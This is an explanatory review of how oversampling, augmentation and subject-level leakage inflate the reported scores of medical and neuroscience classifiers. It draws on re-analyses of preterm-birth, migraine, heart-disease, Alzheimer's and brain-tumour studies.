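Roy's experiment shows that the order matters when the correction creates new examples, but it can't support Roy's conclusion that the inflation comes from the way SMOTE interpolates between cases. Without SMOTE, the only step left before the split was scaling the features, and Roth's results suggest that this has almost no effect. To find out whether interpolation matters, one would have to compare SMOTE with plain copying, and in Roth's experiments the two leaked equally.

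Roy also checked the mechanism directly and found that 36.6% of the synthetic training points had at least one parent in the test set. This is close to the 36% (1 − 0.8²) expected when a fifth of the data is held out and each synthetic point has two parents.

Part of the 26 points isn't leakage, though. Because Roy ran SMOTE before the split, half the test cases were churners instead of 27%, and that alone raises F1. The reported scores confirm the change, because at 27% churners a model with 84% accuracy can't have an F1 above about 0.77, and the reported mean F1 is 0.84.

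From the accuracy and F1 of the clean models, one can work out their approximate sensitivity and specificity, and then the F1 they would have had on a balanced test set. The middle column below contains these calculated values:

| Model | Clean F1 | Clean model, balanced test set | SMOTE before the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Decision tree | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
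| Mean of ten models | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

On average, about 10 of the 26 points come from the class balance of the test set and about 16 from leakage and synthetic cases in the test set. For logistic regression, nearly all of the rise comes from class balance. This fits Roth's finding that models which can't memorise single cases gain little from duplicates.

Accuracy is distorted in the opposite direction. On a balanced test set, the clean models would be about 71% accurate instead of 77%, so the reported rise from 77% to 84% understates the inflation.

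AUC, which doesn't depend on the class balance, rose by an average of 0.054 across the two corrections, SMOTE and class weighting. If class weighting contributed nothing, the rise for SMOTE was about 0.11, somewhat less than the 0.18 that Demircioğlu's rule of thumb would predict for these data.

Roy repeated the experiment on 3,150 customers of an Iranian telephone company and 10,000 bank customers. The reported inflation was 12.7 points of F1 on the telephone data and 30.5 on the bank data, and close to zero on both with class weighting. The 12.7 may be an average over both corrections, like the 13.1 that Roy compares it with. The replications support the basic effect but not Roy's claim that it scales with the imbalance, because the telephone data showed less inflation despite being more imbalanced, with 5.4 negatives per positive against 3.9.

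### Optimism that remains in the right order

Choosing and scoring a model on the same folds gives optimistic results even with correct augmentation. In the 2026 study, Demircioğlu measured an average AUC of 0.754 with five-fold cross-validation and 0.662 on the held-back data. The gap of 0.092 is well below the worst inflation from pre-split SMOTE.

Using ten folds instead of five increased the gap slightly, to 0.102, while averaging over five different divisions into folds reduced it to 0.062. The gap was smaller in datasets with more cases but had no clear relationship with the number of features. Demircioğlu is cautious about the effect of sample size because few of the datasets were large.

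In the 2024 experiments, Demircioğlu chose the best of many models and scored it on the same folds used to choose it, whether oversampling came before or after the split. The AUCs from oversampling after the split were therefore probably too high as well. A study that oversamples before splitting and also chooses its best model this way could overstate its real performance by more than the measured inflation.

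However, the effects of the two errors may not be additive. Roth combined four errors in one experiment: scaling on all data, selecting features on all data, duplicating test rows and choosing settings on the test set. In 92% of the datasets, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

Error bars do little to reveal the inflation. Researchers often compute a 95% interval for a cross-validation score from the spread of scores across folds. Roth found that only 55% of such intervals contained the AUC measured on a large held-out part of the data. The usual formula treats the folds as independent tests, but their training sets overlap heavily.

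Demircioğlu recommends nested cross-validation, which separates choosing a model from scoring it. Within each outer training set, an inner cross-validation chooses the model, which is then tested on the outer fold that was left out. With five outer and ten inner folds, the average AUC estimate was 0.662, the same as on the held-back data. The drawback is computing time, especially with augmentation, because with this many folds a team has to generate its synthetic examples, or train its GAN, 55 times.

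## Medicine: published results re-run with the steps in the right order

In preterm birth prediction, researchers rebuilt a group of suspect studies and ran them with augmentation before and after the train-test split. Near-perfect scores fell to about chance level when the split came first. Re-runs of work on migraine and heart disease also gave much lower scores, although part of that fall comes from other changes to the test. For two papers on cancer metastases, the effect has only been estimated.

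### Preterm birth: 300 recordings and 24 studies

Doctors would like to know weeks ahead which pregnancies will end in preterm birth, meaning birth before 37 completed weeks. One candidate signal is the electrical activity of the uterine muscle, which electrodes on the abdomen can pick up. A public database released in 2008 holds 300 such recordings, each from a different pregnancy, all made at a hospital in Ljubljana, Slovenia. Each recording lasts about 30 minutes, and 38 of the pregnancies ended in preterm birth. Just over half of the recordings date from around week 23 of pregnancy and the rest from around week 31.

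By January 2020, 160 publications had cited the paper that introduced the database. Vandewiele and colleagues found that 24 of these applied machine learning to the recordings and gave clear results. They suspected that 11 had oversampled the data before splitting it. Another eight had run cross-validation on only a subset of the recordings, which avoids the class imbalance but makes the scores noisier. Two had cut the recordings into segments, which risks repeated-measurement leakage.

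Only three studies seemed sound, and their results were modest. In one, adding a new feature raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.60. In another, a threshold on a single feature gave a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 71%. The third was 89% accurate on the 138 later recordings, where always predicting a term birth would be 86% accurate.

### Eleven studies in both orders

To re-run the 11 suspect studies, Vandewiele and colleagues implemented more than fifty features from the papers. They dropped two recordings that were too short and used ten-fold cross-validation with each paper's type of classifier and oversampling method.

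Seven of the papers reported AUCs, which ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. When the team oversampled before the split, the rebuilt versions of these seven had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99. When the team oversampled only the training folds, with default settings, the AUCs of all 11 methods ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, with a mean of 0.54.

Three of the seven studies show the range of methods. Fergus and colleagues (2013) used a support vector machine with SMOTE, and Idowu and colleagues (2015) used a random forest with SMOTE. Jager and colleagues (2018) used quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, with ADASYN, a variant of SMOTE that adds more points where the rare class is hard to separate.

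| Study | Reported AUC | Re-run, wrong order | Re-run, right order | Re-run, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fergus, 2013 | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 | 0.495 |
| Idowu, 2015 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 | 0.438 |
| Jager, 2018 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 | 0.575 |

With the steps in the right order, Jager's method performed best of all 11, but its AUC still fell by 0.37. Idowu's method did slightly worse than guessing, and its published AUC was inflated by 0.49. For the other five papers with AUCs, the inflation was between these two values or just below 0.37.

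The remaining four papers reported only accuracy, from 83% to 97%. Re-runs with the steps in the wrong order came within about three percentage points of these figures, and in the right order the four methods had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.57. A rule that always predicts a term birth is 87% accurate on the original data, so the method reported at 83% would have done worse than that rule if its test set had kept the real class proportions.

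With 38 preterm and 262 term recordings, the AUC of a model that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.05 around 0.5. Most of the clean scores are therefore in the range expected from guessing. The highest, 0.62, is about two and a half standard deviations above 0.5, but because it is the best of 11 attempts, it is weak evidence of a real signal.

Vandewiele and colleagues also tested each feature on its own. The best, which measured how irregular one of the three signals was after filtering, had an AUC of 0.69. However, the team had searched through a few thousand features per signal, and the best of 3,000 independent, useless features would reach about 0.68 by chance.

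### What the re-runs prove

The re-runs show that oversampling before the split is enough to produce scores like the published ones from these recordings. When the data are split first, the methods, as far as the papers describe them, do little better than guessing. The claim that the original teams oversampled first is an inference.

The inference is strong because the clean scores are so far from the published ones. Where a paper left out details, Vandewiele and colleagues filled them in "as optimistically as possible", and where settings were missing, they chose the ones that performed best. These choices should have raised the clean scores.

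The rebuilt versions were not exact copies. The team replaced a feature that one paper did not describe clearly, and they did not attempt feature selection. They consider it very unlikely that these differences could explain near-perfect scores.

The close match between the published scores and the wrong-order re-runs doesn't confirm that the re-runs reproduced the original methods accurately. On these data, the wrong order pushes almost any method's score above 0.9, so a re-run score of 0.96 can be close to a published 0.94 even if the re-run got details of the method wrong. Another serious error, such as testing on training cases, could also have produced a high published score.

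### A misread percentage

Oversampling in the right order helped a little, raising the AUC by 0.02 to 0.11 compared with no oversampling. Vandewiele and colleagues summarise this as a gain of roughly 3 to 10%.

In the 2024 radiomics study, Demircioğlu misread this figure, citing 3 to 10% as the bias that Vandewiele and colleagues had found. Demircioğlu notes that this is less than in radiomics and points out that the preterm dataset has fewer features than cases. But the bias was actually larger than in radiomics. The inflation was 0.36 to 0.49 in the seven preterm studies with AUCs, and at most 0.34 in Demircioğlu's 15 datasets. The class proportions would lead one to expect this, since there were 6.9 term births for every preterm one, compared with a ratio of at most four to one in the radiomics data.

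### Later results on the same recordings

Some later studies avoided oversampling and still reported near-perfect scores. *Spectrotemporal Feature Extraction in EHG Signals and Tocograms* (Jayakody, Jayasooriya and colleagues, 2025) cites the critique by Vandewiele and colleagues and balances the classes by discarding term examples. Its best AUC on the 300 recordings was 0.97.

They had cut each recording into ten three-minute windows, which gave 380 preterm and 2,620 term windows. In each of several runs, they took all the preterm windows and 380 random term windows and ran five-fold cross-validation, splitting by window rather than by recording. This is repeated-measurement leakage, because a preterm window in the test set has, on average, about seven other windows from the same recording in the training set. A term window has only about one, because they discarded most term windows.

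The scores fit this explanation. Logistic regression, which can't easily memorise individual recordings, had an AUC of 0.76, while CatBoost, a gradient-boosting method that can, had 0.97. But a flexible model could also be better at finding a real signal, so the gap doesn't measure the leakage.

The same paper's headline result, an AUC of 0.9988, comes from a newer dataset of 13 term and 13 preterm recordings, again split by window. A year later, much the same group published a follow-up on these 26 recordings, *Empirical mode decomposition and interpretable machine learning for preterm birth classification* (Tilakarathna, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026). It kept all windows from one recording together, and its best AUC was 0.82.

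The drop from 0.9988 to 0.82 doesn't measure leakage alone either, because the follow-up also used different features and scored whole recordings instead of windows. The 0.82 may also be too high. The 26 recordings come from only 18 pregnancies, and the public data don't identify which recordings come from the same pregnancy, so the group could not keep each pregnancy on one side of the split. Tilakarathna and colleagues also note that they chose their model and some of their settings using the same data they used for the final score.

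Adetunji (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, ran a grouped cross-validation on the 300 recordings. The model was a regularised logistic regression with 92 features per recording, and every step that learns from data was confined to the training folds. The AUC was 0.493, no better than chance.

The reported 95% interval, 0.467 to 0.520, looks too narrow. It is about as wide as one would expect if the study's 3,000 pooled predictions were independent, but they came from testing the same 300 recordings ten times. With 38 preterm births, the interval should extend roughly 0.10 on either side of the estimate. The result would be compatible with a weak signal, such as an AUC of 0.58.

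A linear model on hand-made features could also miss a pattern that another method would find. Adetunji cites an earlier neural network that reached AUCs of about 0.74 to 0.78 on the same database, also with grouping by recording, and leaves open why the results differ. So it is still unclear whether the recordings can help predict preterm birth. Both grouped results are far below the 0.97 that Jayakody and colleagues obtained by dividing windows.

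### Two estimates for metastasis papers

Demircioğlu also questions two published radiology and oncology results without re-running them. The first is a proof-of-concept study by Hinzpeter and colleagues, who reported that a model could detect bone metastases from prostate cancer in CT scans where radiologists see nothing, with an AUC of 0.85. According to Demircioğlu, they describe oversampling the data before splitting it. They used MWMOTE, a SMOTE variant also included in Demircioğlu's own experiment.

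The larger class in their data was about 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. Demircioğlu estimates an inflation of 0.15 to 0.20 from the relationship between imbalance and inflation in the 15 datasets, which would put the true AUC at 0.65 to 0.70. The rule of thumb of 0.10 per unit of imbalance, counted from balanced classes, gives an inflation of 0.13 and a true AUC of 0.72. Either estimate would cast doubt on the claim that the model finds invisible metastases with high accuracy. But inflation varies a lot between datasets with the same imbalance, so nobody can know this model's true AUC without re-running it.

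The second result comes from Liu and colleagues, who predicted lung metastases in patients with thyroid cancer. Of the 9,738 patients, 212 had such metastases. The team balanced the classes before training. The AUC was 0.99 when they oversampled and 0.85 when they undersampled.

Since undersampling before the split leaks little, Demircioğlu treats 0.85 as roughly unbiased and the difference of 0.14 as inflation. This is better evidence than the estimate for bone metastases because both scores come from the same patients. But undersampling also discards data. If the team balanced the classes completely, only 424 patients were left, and a model trained on all the data, with the steps in the right order, might have scored above 0.85. The inflation could then be smaller than 0.14.

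### Migraine subtypes

A re-run on migraine data changed the scoring measure as well as the order of the steps. The data describe 400 patients from a hospital in Colombia, with 22 clinical features and seven migraine subtypes that range in size from 14 to 247 patients. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported accuracies of 88% to 99.7% after applying SMOTE to the whole dataset. Reddy and Reddy (2025) reported 95.8% to 99.5%.

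Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance*, rebuilt the classifiers from both papers. They used the published settings where the papers gave them and software defaults elsewhere. They ran five-fold cross-validation twice, once without augmentation and once with SMOTE applied only to the training folds.

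They scored the models by macro-F1, which is the F1 score computed for each subtype separately and then averaged, so that a subtype with 14 patients counts as much as one with 247. These are the results for the models from Khan and colleagues:

| Model | Published accuracy, SMOTE before the split | Macro-F1, SMOTE in training only | Macro-F1, no SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 99.7% | 0.702 | 0.803 |
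| Nearest neighbours | 97.1% | 0.635 | 0.710 |
| Support vector machine | 94.6% | 0.681 | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 88.5% | 0.729 | 0.739 |
| Decision tree | 88.2% | 0.610 | 0.556 |

The neural network's 0.803 was the highest clean score for any model from the two papers. Nearest neighbours, which gains more from leakage than most methods, fell from second place to fourth.

Applied in the right order, SMOTE lowered the score for six of the eight rebuilt models. Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo suggest that the subtypes overlap, so points interpolated within one subtype land among patients of another. If they are right, the published papers reported a large benefit from SMOTE on data where it mostly makes models worse.

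The two researchers warn against directly comparing the 99.7% accuracy with the macro-F1 of 0.80. Accuracy depends mostly on the common subtypes, which are easier to classify here. A new model that the researchers trained had a macro-F1 of 0.845, but most of its errors were in two rare subtypes with 38 patients between them. The other five subtypes had a mean F1 of 0.94, so this model's accuracy was probably above 90%. By the same reasoning, the rebuilt neural network may have been about 90% accurate, and the published accuracy may have been inflated by 10 percentage points rather than the 20 that subtracting the two figures would give.

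That estimate assumes a test set with the real class proportions. If Khan and colleagues made all seven subtypes equally large before splitting, their accuracy was in effect the average sensitivity across subtypes, which gives each subtype the same weight, as macro-F1 does. The drop of about 20 points would then be a better estimate of the inflation. Scoring the wrong-order version by macro-F1 would show how large the inflation is, but the re-analysis didn't include this.

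### Heart disease in a survey of 300,000 people

The heart disease study used 306,939 records, so its sample isn't small. Iacobescu and colleagues (2024) used a US health survey in which about 8% of respondents had heart disease. Their nearest-neighbour classifier had an accuracy of 99% and an AUC of about 0.99.

Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, point out that Iacobescu et al. describe balancing the dataset before splitting it 70/30. The balancing method, SMOTE-ENN, runs SMOTE and then deletes points whose nearest neighbours have a different label. It enlarged the dataset to 472,485 records.

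Eltawil and colleagues re-ran four models on the same survey with the same 18 features. They first followed the published steps, then applied SMOTE-ENN only to the training data, and finally replaced it with random undersampling of the training data. The accuracies were:

| Model | Published | Re-run, wrong order | Re-run, right order | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
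| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The reconstruction closely matched the published figures for gradient boosting and random forests, but was seven points lower for nearest neighbours. Either it lacks some detail of the original nearest-neighbour model, or the original analysis had another problem.

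The published nearest-neighbours model used only two neighbours, a number that an automatic search had selected. Eltawil and colleagues find this suspiciously small for such a large dataset. A search on leaky data will tend to select few neighbours, because the closest ones are often synthetic points related to the one being classified. Nearest neighbours was the best of these four methods in the original paper. It came third when the steps were run in the right order, and last with undersampling.

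Synthetic near-copies can't explain the whole fall in accuracy, because logistic regression lost as much as nearest neighbours did. Its accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.68, although with only 18 features and hundreds of thousands of records it can hardly make use of near-copies. Two other effects of SMOTE-ENN probably explain most of the drop in logistic regression's accuracy.

SMOTE-ENN changes the class proportions and also deletes records. With 8% positives, full balancing would give about 565,000 records, so SMOTE-ENN must have deleted roughly 90,000. These were points surrounded by the other class and therefore the hardest to classify. Deleting them before the split also removes them from the test set, which makes the test easier for every kind of model.

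Eltawil and colleagues regard accuracies of around 80% as realistic and in line with other work. But labeling everyone in this survey healthy would be 92% accurate, better than any of the corrected models. The comment shows that the 99% accuracy doesn't hold up, but we would need AUCs, or sensitivity and specificity, to judge how well the corrected models separate sick people from healthy ones.

### Lung cancer staging with both orders as options

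In one recent paper, the researchers ran both orders themselves and treated them as alternative strategies. Eley, Hlaing and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Boosted Trees for Cancer Staging*, predicted the stage of lung cancer in 398 patients from 107 features of their CT scans, plus age, sex and number of tumours. Of these patients, 277 had advanced cancer (stage III) and 121 had stage I or II. The team trained XGBoost models either to separate early from advanced cancer or to distinguish all three stages, and averaged the accuracy over 100 random 80/20 splits:

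| Task | SMOTE before the split | SMOTE in training only |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Three classes | 90.3% | 76.0% |

The accuracy of over 90% given in the paper's summary comes from the wrong order, with SMOTE applied before the split. Eley and colleagues mention the risk of data leakage but conclude that SMOTE before the split "may be preferred in exploratory settings", for finding informative features and best-case performance, and that SMOTE after the split is more appropriate for judging how a model would do in practice.

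They attribute the lower scores from running the steps in the right order partly to a lack of rare-class examples in the training data. But the training sets were about the same in both versions. In the three-class task, each had about 665 points, balanced across the stages, and about 97 of these were real patients with stage I or II. The versions differed in which patients the synthetic points came from and in what the test set contained.

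The wrong order also made the harder task look easier. Distinguishing three stages should be harder than distinguishing two groups, and its accuracy was lower when the steps were in the right order but higher when they were in the wrong order. Eley and colleagues suggest that three classes let the model learn finer distinctions, but they also mention the synthetic data in the test set. The second explanation fits the numbers better, because balancing three classes takes 433 synthetic patients, or 52% of the enlarged dataset, compared with 156, or 28%, for two classes.

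The differences in accuracy, 7 and 14 percentage points, don't measure leakage alone, because the test sets also differed in their class proportions. With the steps in the right order, the test sets kept the real proportions, so always predicting advanced cancer would be right 70% of the time. On the balanced test sets, it would be right half the time with two classes and a third of the time with three. The three-class accuracy with the steps in the right order is only six percentage points above that 70%.

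Eley and colleagues propose repairing the first strategy by removing the synthetic patients from the test set or checking their labels. Neither fix would address synthetic training points that were generated from patients in the test set. Finding informative features didn't require the wrong order, since both orders led to the same 12 features in the three-class task.

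## Neuroscience: brain scans and EEG with many examples from few people

Brain studies often turn a few dozen participants into thousands of examples by cutting each person's data into pieces and sometimes adding synthetic copies. If researchers then split the examples at random, one person's pieces and their synthetic copies can end up in both the training and test sets. This leakage can raise accuracy at recognising Alzheimer's disease from chance level to over 99%. Almost all of the measured inflation comes from having the same people in both sets, but hardly anyone has tested the effect of augmentation separately.

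### From one person to hundreds of examples

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a three-dimensional scan, which many teams cut into flat slices so that they can use networks designed for photographs. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers cut the recording into windows of a few seconds. *Leakage-Safe Empirical Benchmarking of EEG-Based Machine Learning Pipelines for Dementia Classification* (Wang, Madarasingha and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 88 people, with an average length of 13 minutes. Its ten-second windows start every five seconds, which gives about 157 windows per person and nearly 14,000 in total.

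Placing one person's slices or windows in both the training and test sets is repeated-measurement leakage, because they are real measurements rather than synthetic data. Overlapping windows are a borderline case because each shares half its samples with the next. A random split can therefore put the same five seconds of brain activity in both sets, much as copying the data would.

Augmentation adds synthetic examples to the many already taken from each person. *A fine-tuned convolutional neural network model for accurate Alzheimer's disease classification* used flips and rotations by 45, 90 and 180 degrees to enlarge a set of 5,000 images to 10,254. Wang and colleagues made one altered version of each training window by changing the strength of each channel by up to 5% and adding weak noise. Other teams generate whole scans with a GAN, as in *Analysis of deep convolutional GAN-based data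 augmentation*.

Splitting the data by person keeps a rotated slice or a noise-added EEG window in the same set as its original, but it can't do this for a GAN-generated scan, which is based on scans from many people.

### Alzheimer's disease from MRI slices

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 studies that applied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard type of network for images, to MRI scans. It lists 17 with clear or possible leakage, including one that leaked on purpose to measure the effect. Of the other 16, six had clear leakage and ten were described too vaguely to tell.

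Nine of the 16 studies may have had no independent test set, and eight may have put the same person in several sets. Six may have had what Wen and colleagues call a "late split", meaning that the researchers augmented the data, selected features or pre-trained part of the network before setting the test data aside. Four of these six may also have put the same person in several sets, and the other two may also have had no independent test set.

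Suspect studies reported higher accuracy in telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The 11 suspect studies had accuracies of 85% to 100%, with a median of 96%, while the 13 with no detected leakage had 76% to 91%, with a median of 88%. Every study that scored above 91% was suspect. The studies differ in patients and methods, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of leakage.

Wen and colleagues then built and tested their own networks. They split the data by person at the start and left the test sets untouched until the end of peer review. Networks that used slices did worse than those that used three-dimensional data, and none beat a support vector machine. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) quotes the key comparison, on 336 patients and 330 healthy people. Balanced accuracy on the validation data was 79% with a split by person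 and reached 100% with a split by slice.

Yagis and colleagues ran the same comparison on several datasets with three CNNs and five-fold cross-validation. These are the accuracies per slice, averaged here over the three networks:

| Dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 67% | 97% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples from OASIS | 34 | 55% | 99% |
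| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 51% | 95% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 68% | 96% |
| Early Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 48% | 95% |
| Early Parkinson's, Versilia | 34 | 49% | 95% |

In the most informative test, each person got a random label, shared by all of that person's slices. A network could reach 95% only by recognising people, so having the same people in the training and test sets can produce a score that high even without synthetic examples.

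Shrinking the OASIS sample from 200 to 34 people raised the inflation from 30 to 44 percentage points. Most of the increase came from the clean score, which fell by 12 points because the networks were trained on fewer people.

An earlier study by Hon and Khan reported 96% accuracy on the same 200 OASIS participants, and their code showed that they had split the data by slice. With similar networks, Yagis and colleagues got about 97% when they split by slice and 66% when they split by person.

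Some of the scores without leakage may be too low. Several of the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this overfitting might have improved the results for new people. The inflation would then be smaller, although low scores without leakage can't explain the result with random labels.

A slice-level split doesn't always reproduce the published figures. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* reports a failed attempt to replicate Odusami and colleagues' near-perfect results on functional MRI, which tracks brain activity over time. Splitting by slice gave much higher accuracy than splitting by person, but the median was only 84%. For one pair of disease stages, the median was 80%, compared with the published 99.99%. The original study may have had another problem, or the replication may have missed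 some detail of the method.

### EEG segments and the people they come from

In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) took two published neural networks and changed only how they split the data. Both networks had originally been tested with the same people in the training and test sets. The first dataset had 49 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 49 people who complained of memory problems but showed no impairment on tests. Each person's five minutes of EEG, cut into two-second segments, gives about 150 segments. In ten-fold cross-validation with a random split, a test segment has around 134 others from the same person in the training set.

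Accuracy was 99.8% when segments were divided at random and 53.0% when whole people were held out. The second figure ranged from 43.1% to 64.8%, so it is compatible with guessing. The Alzheimer's patients were ten years older on average, so picking up on age could have helped a classifier, but the network still failed on new people.

The second dataset had 14 epilepsy patients, and the task was to classify 1.5-second segments as seizure or non-seizure. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. The inflation is smaller because every patient has segments of both kinds, so recognising the patient doesn't reveal the answer. The random split could still put segments of the same seizure in both the training and test sets, which probably accounts for part of the 14-point drop.

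Brookshire and colleagues also checked 63 papers that used deep learning on EEG to identify disorders. Only 17 clearly kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set. Another 39 split the data by segment, so the same person could appear in both sets. Three used both methods, and four were unclear. The figure of 39 may be somewhat high because it includes papers that divided recordings into segments without mentioning that they kept each person's segments together. It also includes studies that trained a separate model for each patient, where testing on the same patient can be legitimate.

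### Repeated participants in brain-connectivity data

In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to plain copying. They predicted age, a reasoning score and attention problems from functional connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. In one condition they repeated 5%, 10% or 20% of the participants in the dataset, as might happen if someone accidentally duplicated files.

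In a dataset of 424 to 605 young people, repeating 20% of participants had these effects on the correlation between predicted and actual values:

| Predicted measure | Clean correlation | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Reasoning score | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The copies inflated the results more when the real signal was weaker. The model was ridge regression, which is linear but could still memorise participants because it had several features for each one. The 268 brain regions form 35,778 pairs, and Rosenblatt and colleagues kept the most relevant 5%, which left about 1,800 features. Across four datasets, the inflation was 0.04 to 0.29 with ridge regression, up to 0.45 with support vector regression, and at most 0.17 with a simpler method.

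Leakage through close relatives had a much smaller effect than leakage through copies. In a sample of 563 pairs of twins, allowing twins to be split between the training and test sets raised the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.04.

To test the effect of sample size, Rosenblatt and colleagues drew samples of 100 to 400 people from each dataset. Their figures mostly show that leakage has a less predictable effect in small samples, though they conclude that small samples make it worse. When they ignored family ties in predicting reasoning, for example, the change in correlation ranged from −0.34 to 0.25 with 100 people and from −0.12 to 0.13 with 400. So a leak can even coincide with a lower score in a small study.

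Repeating the cross-validation didn't remove the inflation caused by copied participants. For reasoning in samples of 400 people from the largest dataset, the inflation ranged from 0.17 to 0.43 in single runs and from 0.21 to 0.33 in medians of ten runs.

### Why the effect of augmentation is hard to isolate

None of these experiments isolates pre-split augmentation. Brookshire and colleagues compared ways of dividing real segments, and Yagis and colleagues did not test a late split. In the review by Wen and colleagues, every study with a late split also had another suspected flaw. Rosenblatt and colleagues came closest by copying participants, but they added only one copy of every fifth person, far fewer than the several copies per case that balancing classes can require. *Risk of data leakage in estimating the diagnostic performance*, the study of psychiatric diagnosis, measured both errors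 together.

With this kind of data, leakage from augmentation is hard to separate from leakage caused by having the same person in the training and test sets. If a rotated copy of a test slice is in the training set, the person is too. A clean experiment would need one image per person, so that synthetic copies were the only overlap. Augmentation also has little room to raise accuracy further, because a random split by slice already gives about 95% to 99% in the experiments by Yagis and colleagues.

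### Downloads that already contain augmented images

Splitting before augmenting doesn't help if someone else has already augmented the data. This is a problem with popular Alzheimer's collections on Kaggle, a website where users share datasets. One collection has 6,400 MRI slices in four stages, from no dementia to moderate dementia, with only 64 in the moderate stage. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention*, which uses this collection, notes that it has no subject identifiers, so nobody can split it by person.

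An augmented version with 33,984 images also circulates. Alsalem, Elbashir and colleagues (2026), in *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer's Disease Staging Using MRI*, used a download of 40,384 images, which is exactly the sum of the two. Subtracting the original images from each class shows what the augmentation must have done:

| Stage | Original images | Images in the download | Altered versions per original |
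|---|---|---|---|
| No dementia | 3,200 | 12,800 | 3 |
| Very mild | 2,240 | 11,200 | 4 |
| Mild | 896 | 9,856 | 10 |
| Moderate | 64 | 6,528 | 101 |

The last column contains only whole numbers, which would be very unlikely if the extra images came from anywhere else. So the 6,528 images of moderate dementia appear to come from only 64 slices. In a random five-fold split, for each of these images in the test fold, the training set would contain about 81 others from the same slice. Even an image of a brain without dementia would have at least one such image in the training set 99% of the time.

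Alsalem and colleagues call their cross-validation leakage-free because they split the data before applying their own crops, rotations and flips. They acknowledge that the downloaded dataset already contained augmented images, but they included every slice. Their mean F1 of 0.991 is therefore little evidence of how well the model would perform on new patients. They also write that the slices are organised by subject, which is hard to reconcile with the missing identifiers.

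Other papers handle the collection differently, with varying success:

- *Intelligent Alzheimer's diagnosis and disability assessment* divides the 33,984 augmented images at random, 80/10/10. It warns that neighbouring slices of one scan may be in different sets, but describes the validation and test images as unaltered, although the whole collection is augmented.
- *GPTNeXt* trains on the augmented images of a second version of the collection and tests on the originals. It states that the augmented images came from a different source and that no test image has a variant in training. If this version was made like the first, every test image has at least three.
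- *PCA-Enhanced Deep Features for Alzheimer's Disease Stage Classification with EFMM* uses 6,400 images and describes the augmented set as a remedy for their imbalance. It claims only image-level accuracy, because nobody can verify that the people are separate.

More such datasets are still appearing. *Augmented Alzheimer MRI 4-Classes Dataset* (Li, 2026) contains 12,800 balanced images that also came through Kaggle. Raising each of the four classes in the 6,400-image collection to 3,200 images would give the same total. If Li started from that collection, each of the 64 images of moderate dementia would have about 50 versions.

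Even when a downloaded dataset contains no ready-made copies, researchers can't reliably split it by person if it has no identifiers. In *ConvNeXt–KAN*, Islam, Hossen and colleagues (2026) used 86,437 OASIS slices from Kaggle and copied rare-class images only after setting the test data aside. They acknowledge that slices from one person may still be in both the training and test data. Accuracy was 94.5% on their test set and 61.6% on a separate Alzheimer's collection. Differences between scanners and patients could also explain much of that drop, so it doesn't measure leakage.

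### An audit of brain-tumour images

There seems to be no published audit of the augmented Alzheimer's collections, but researchers have examined a similar collection for brain tumours. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,200 Kaggle images, which the curator divided into 5,600 for training and 1,600 for testing. The curator had said that this second version of the collection contained no duplicates and no overlap between the two sets.

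Duong and colleagues found that 1,269 of the test images, or 79%, had a copy in the training set. They also matched images to an older public collection that identifies patients. Of the 917 test images they traced to it, 915 came from patients who also had images in the training set. The team identified 203 augmented images by the "aug" in their file names, split almost evenly between the training and test sets, and found the likely original of all but one.

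Ordinary duplicate detection misses many of these copies because a flipped or rotated image has a different digital fingerprint. To find them, Duong and colleagues had to compare images under all eight combinations of mirroring and right-angle rotation. Their first audit, which hadn't done this, left 832 test images that looked clean. Their second audit did, and also excluded shared patients, which left 87. A collection with 45-degree rotations would need an even broader search.

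Grouping by patient and by the newly found copies lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with grouping only by the duplicates from the first audit. This drop is much smaller than the inflation in the Alzheimer's experiments, probably because a tumour is visible in the slice and a network can learn to classify it without recognising the patient.

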